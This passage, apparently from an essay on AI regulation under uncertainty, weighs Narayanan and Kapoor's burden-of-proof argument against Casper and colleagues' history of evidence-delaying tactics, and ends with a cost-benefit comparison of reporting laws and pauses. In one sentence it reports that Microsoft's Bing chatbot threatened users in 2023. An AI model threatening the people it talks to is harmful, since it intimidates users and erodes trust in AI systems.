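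Another reader of the essay made the stronger objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is in a footnote, where they say that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a moral principle, and someone who never agreed to be exposed to the risk could reasonably want the developers to carry that burden.

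Casper and colleagues draw on the history of industries that delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. In 1965 a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco wanted no action "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues quote both alongside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, and ask readers to guess which is which.

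They also argue that waiting for evidence favours whoever controls that evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the behaviour but never published a full account of what went wrong. Some dangers also leave no trace until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect the warnings.

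The weakness of this history is its choice of cases. Tobacco and climate change are famous because the danger was real. The paper leaves out the missile gap, where a demand for better evidence would have been right. People who ask for more evidence may also be sincere, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge when they warn against treating them all as one camp.

Their best reply is to separate substantive rules from rules that produce information. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they say it is a reason to adopt the information-producing ones. This brings them close to Narayanan and Kapoor, since reporting duties and independent testing would be useful even if AI turned out to pose little danger.

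The remaining disagreement is about expensive measures. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of damage. A reporting law that costs $100 million and removes a tenth of the risk is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.01%. A pause that costs $500 billion and removes half the risk is worth its cost only if the chance is above 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support the reporting law, but only the second should support the pause.
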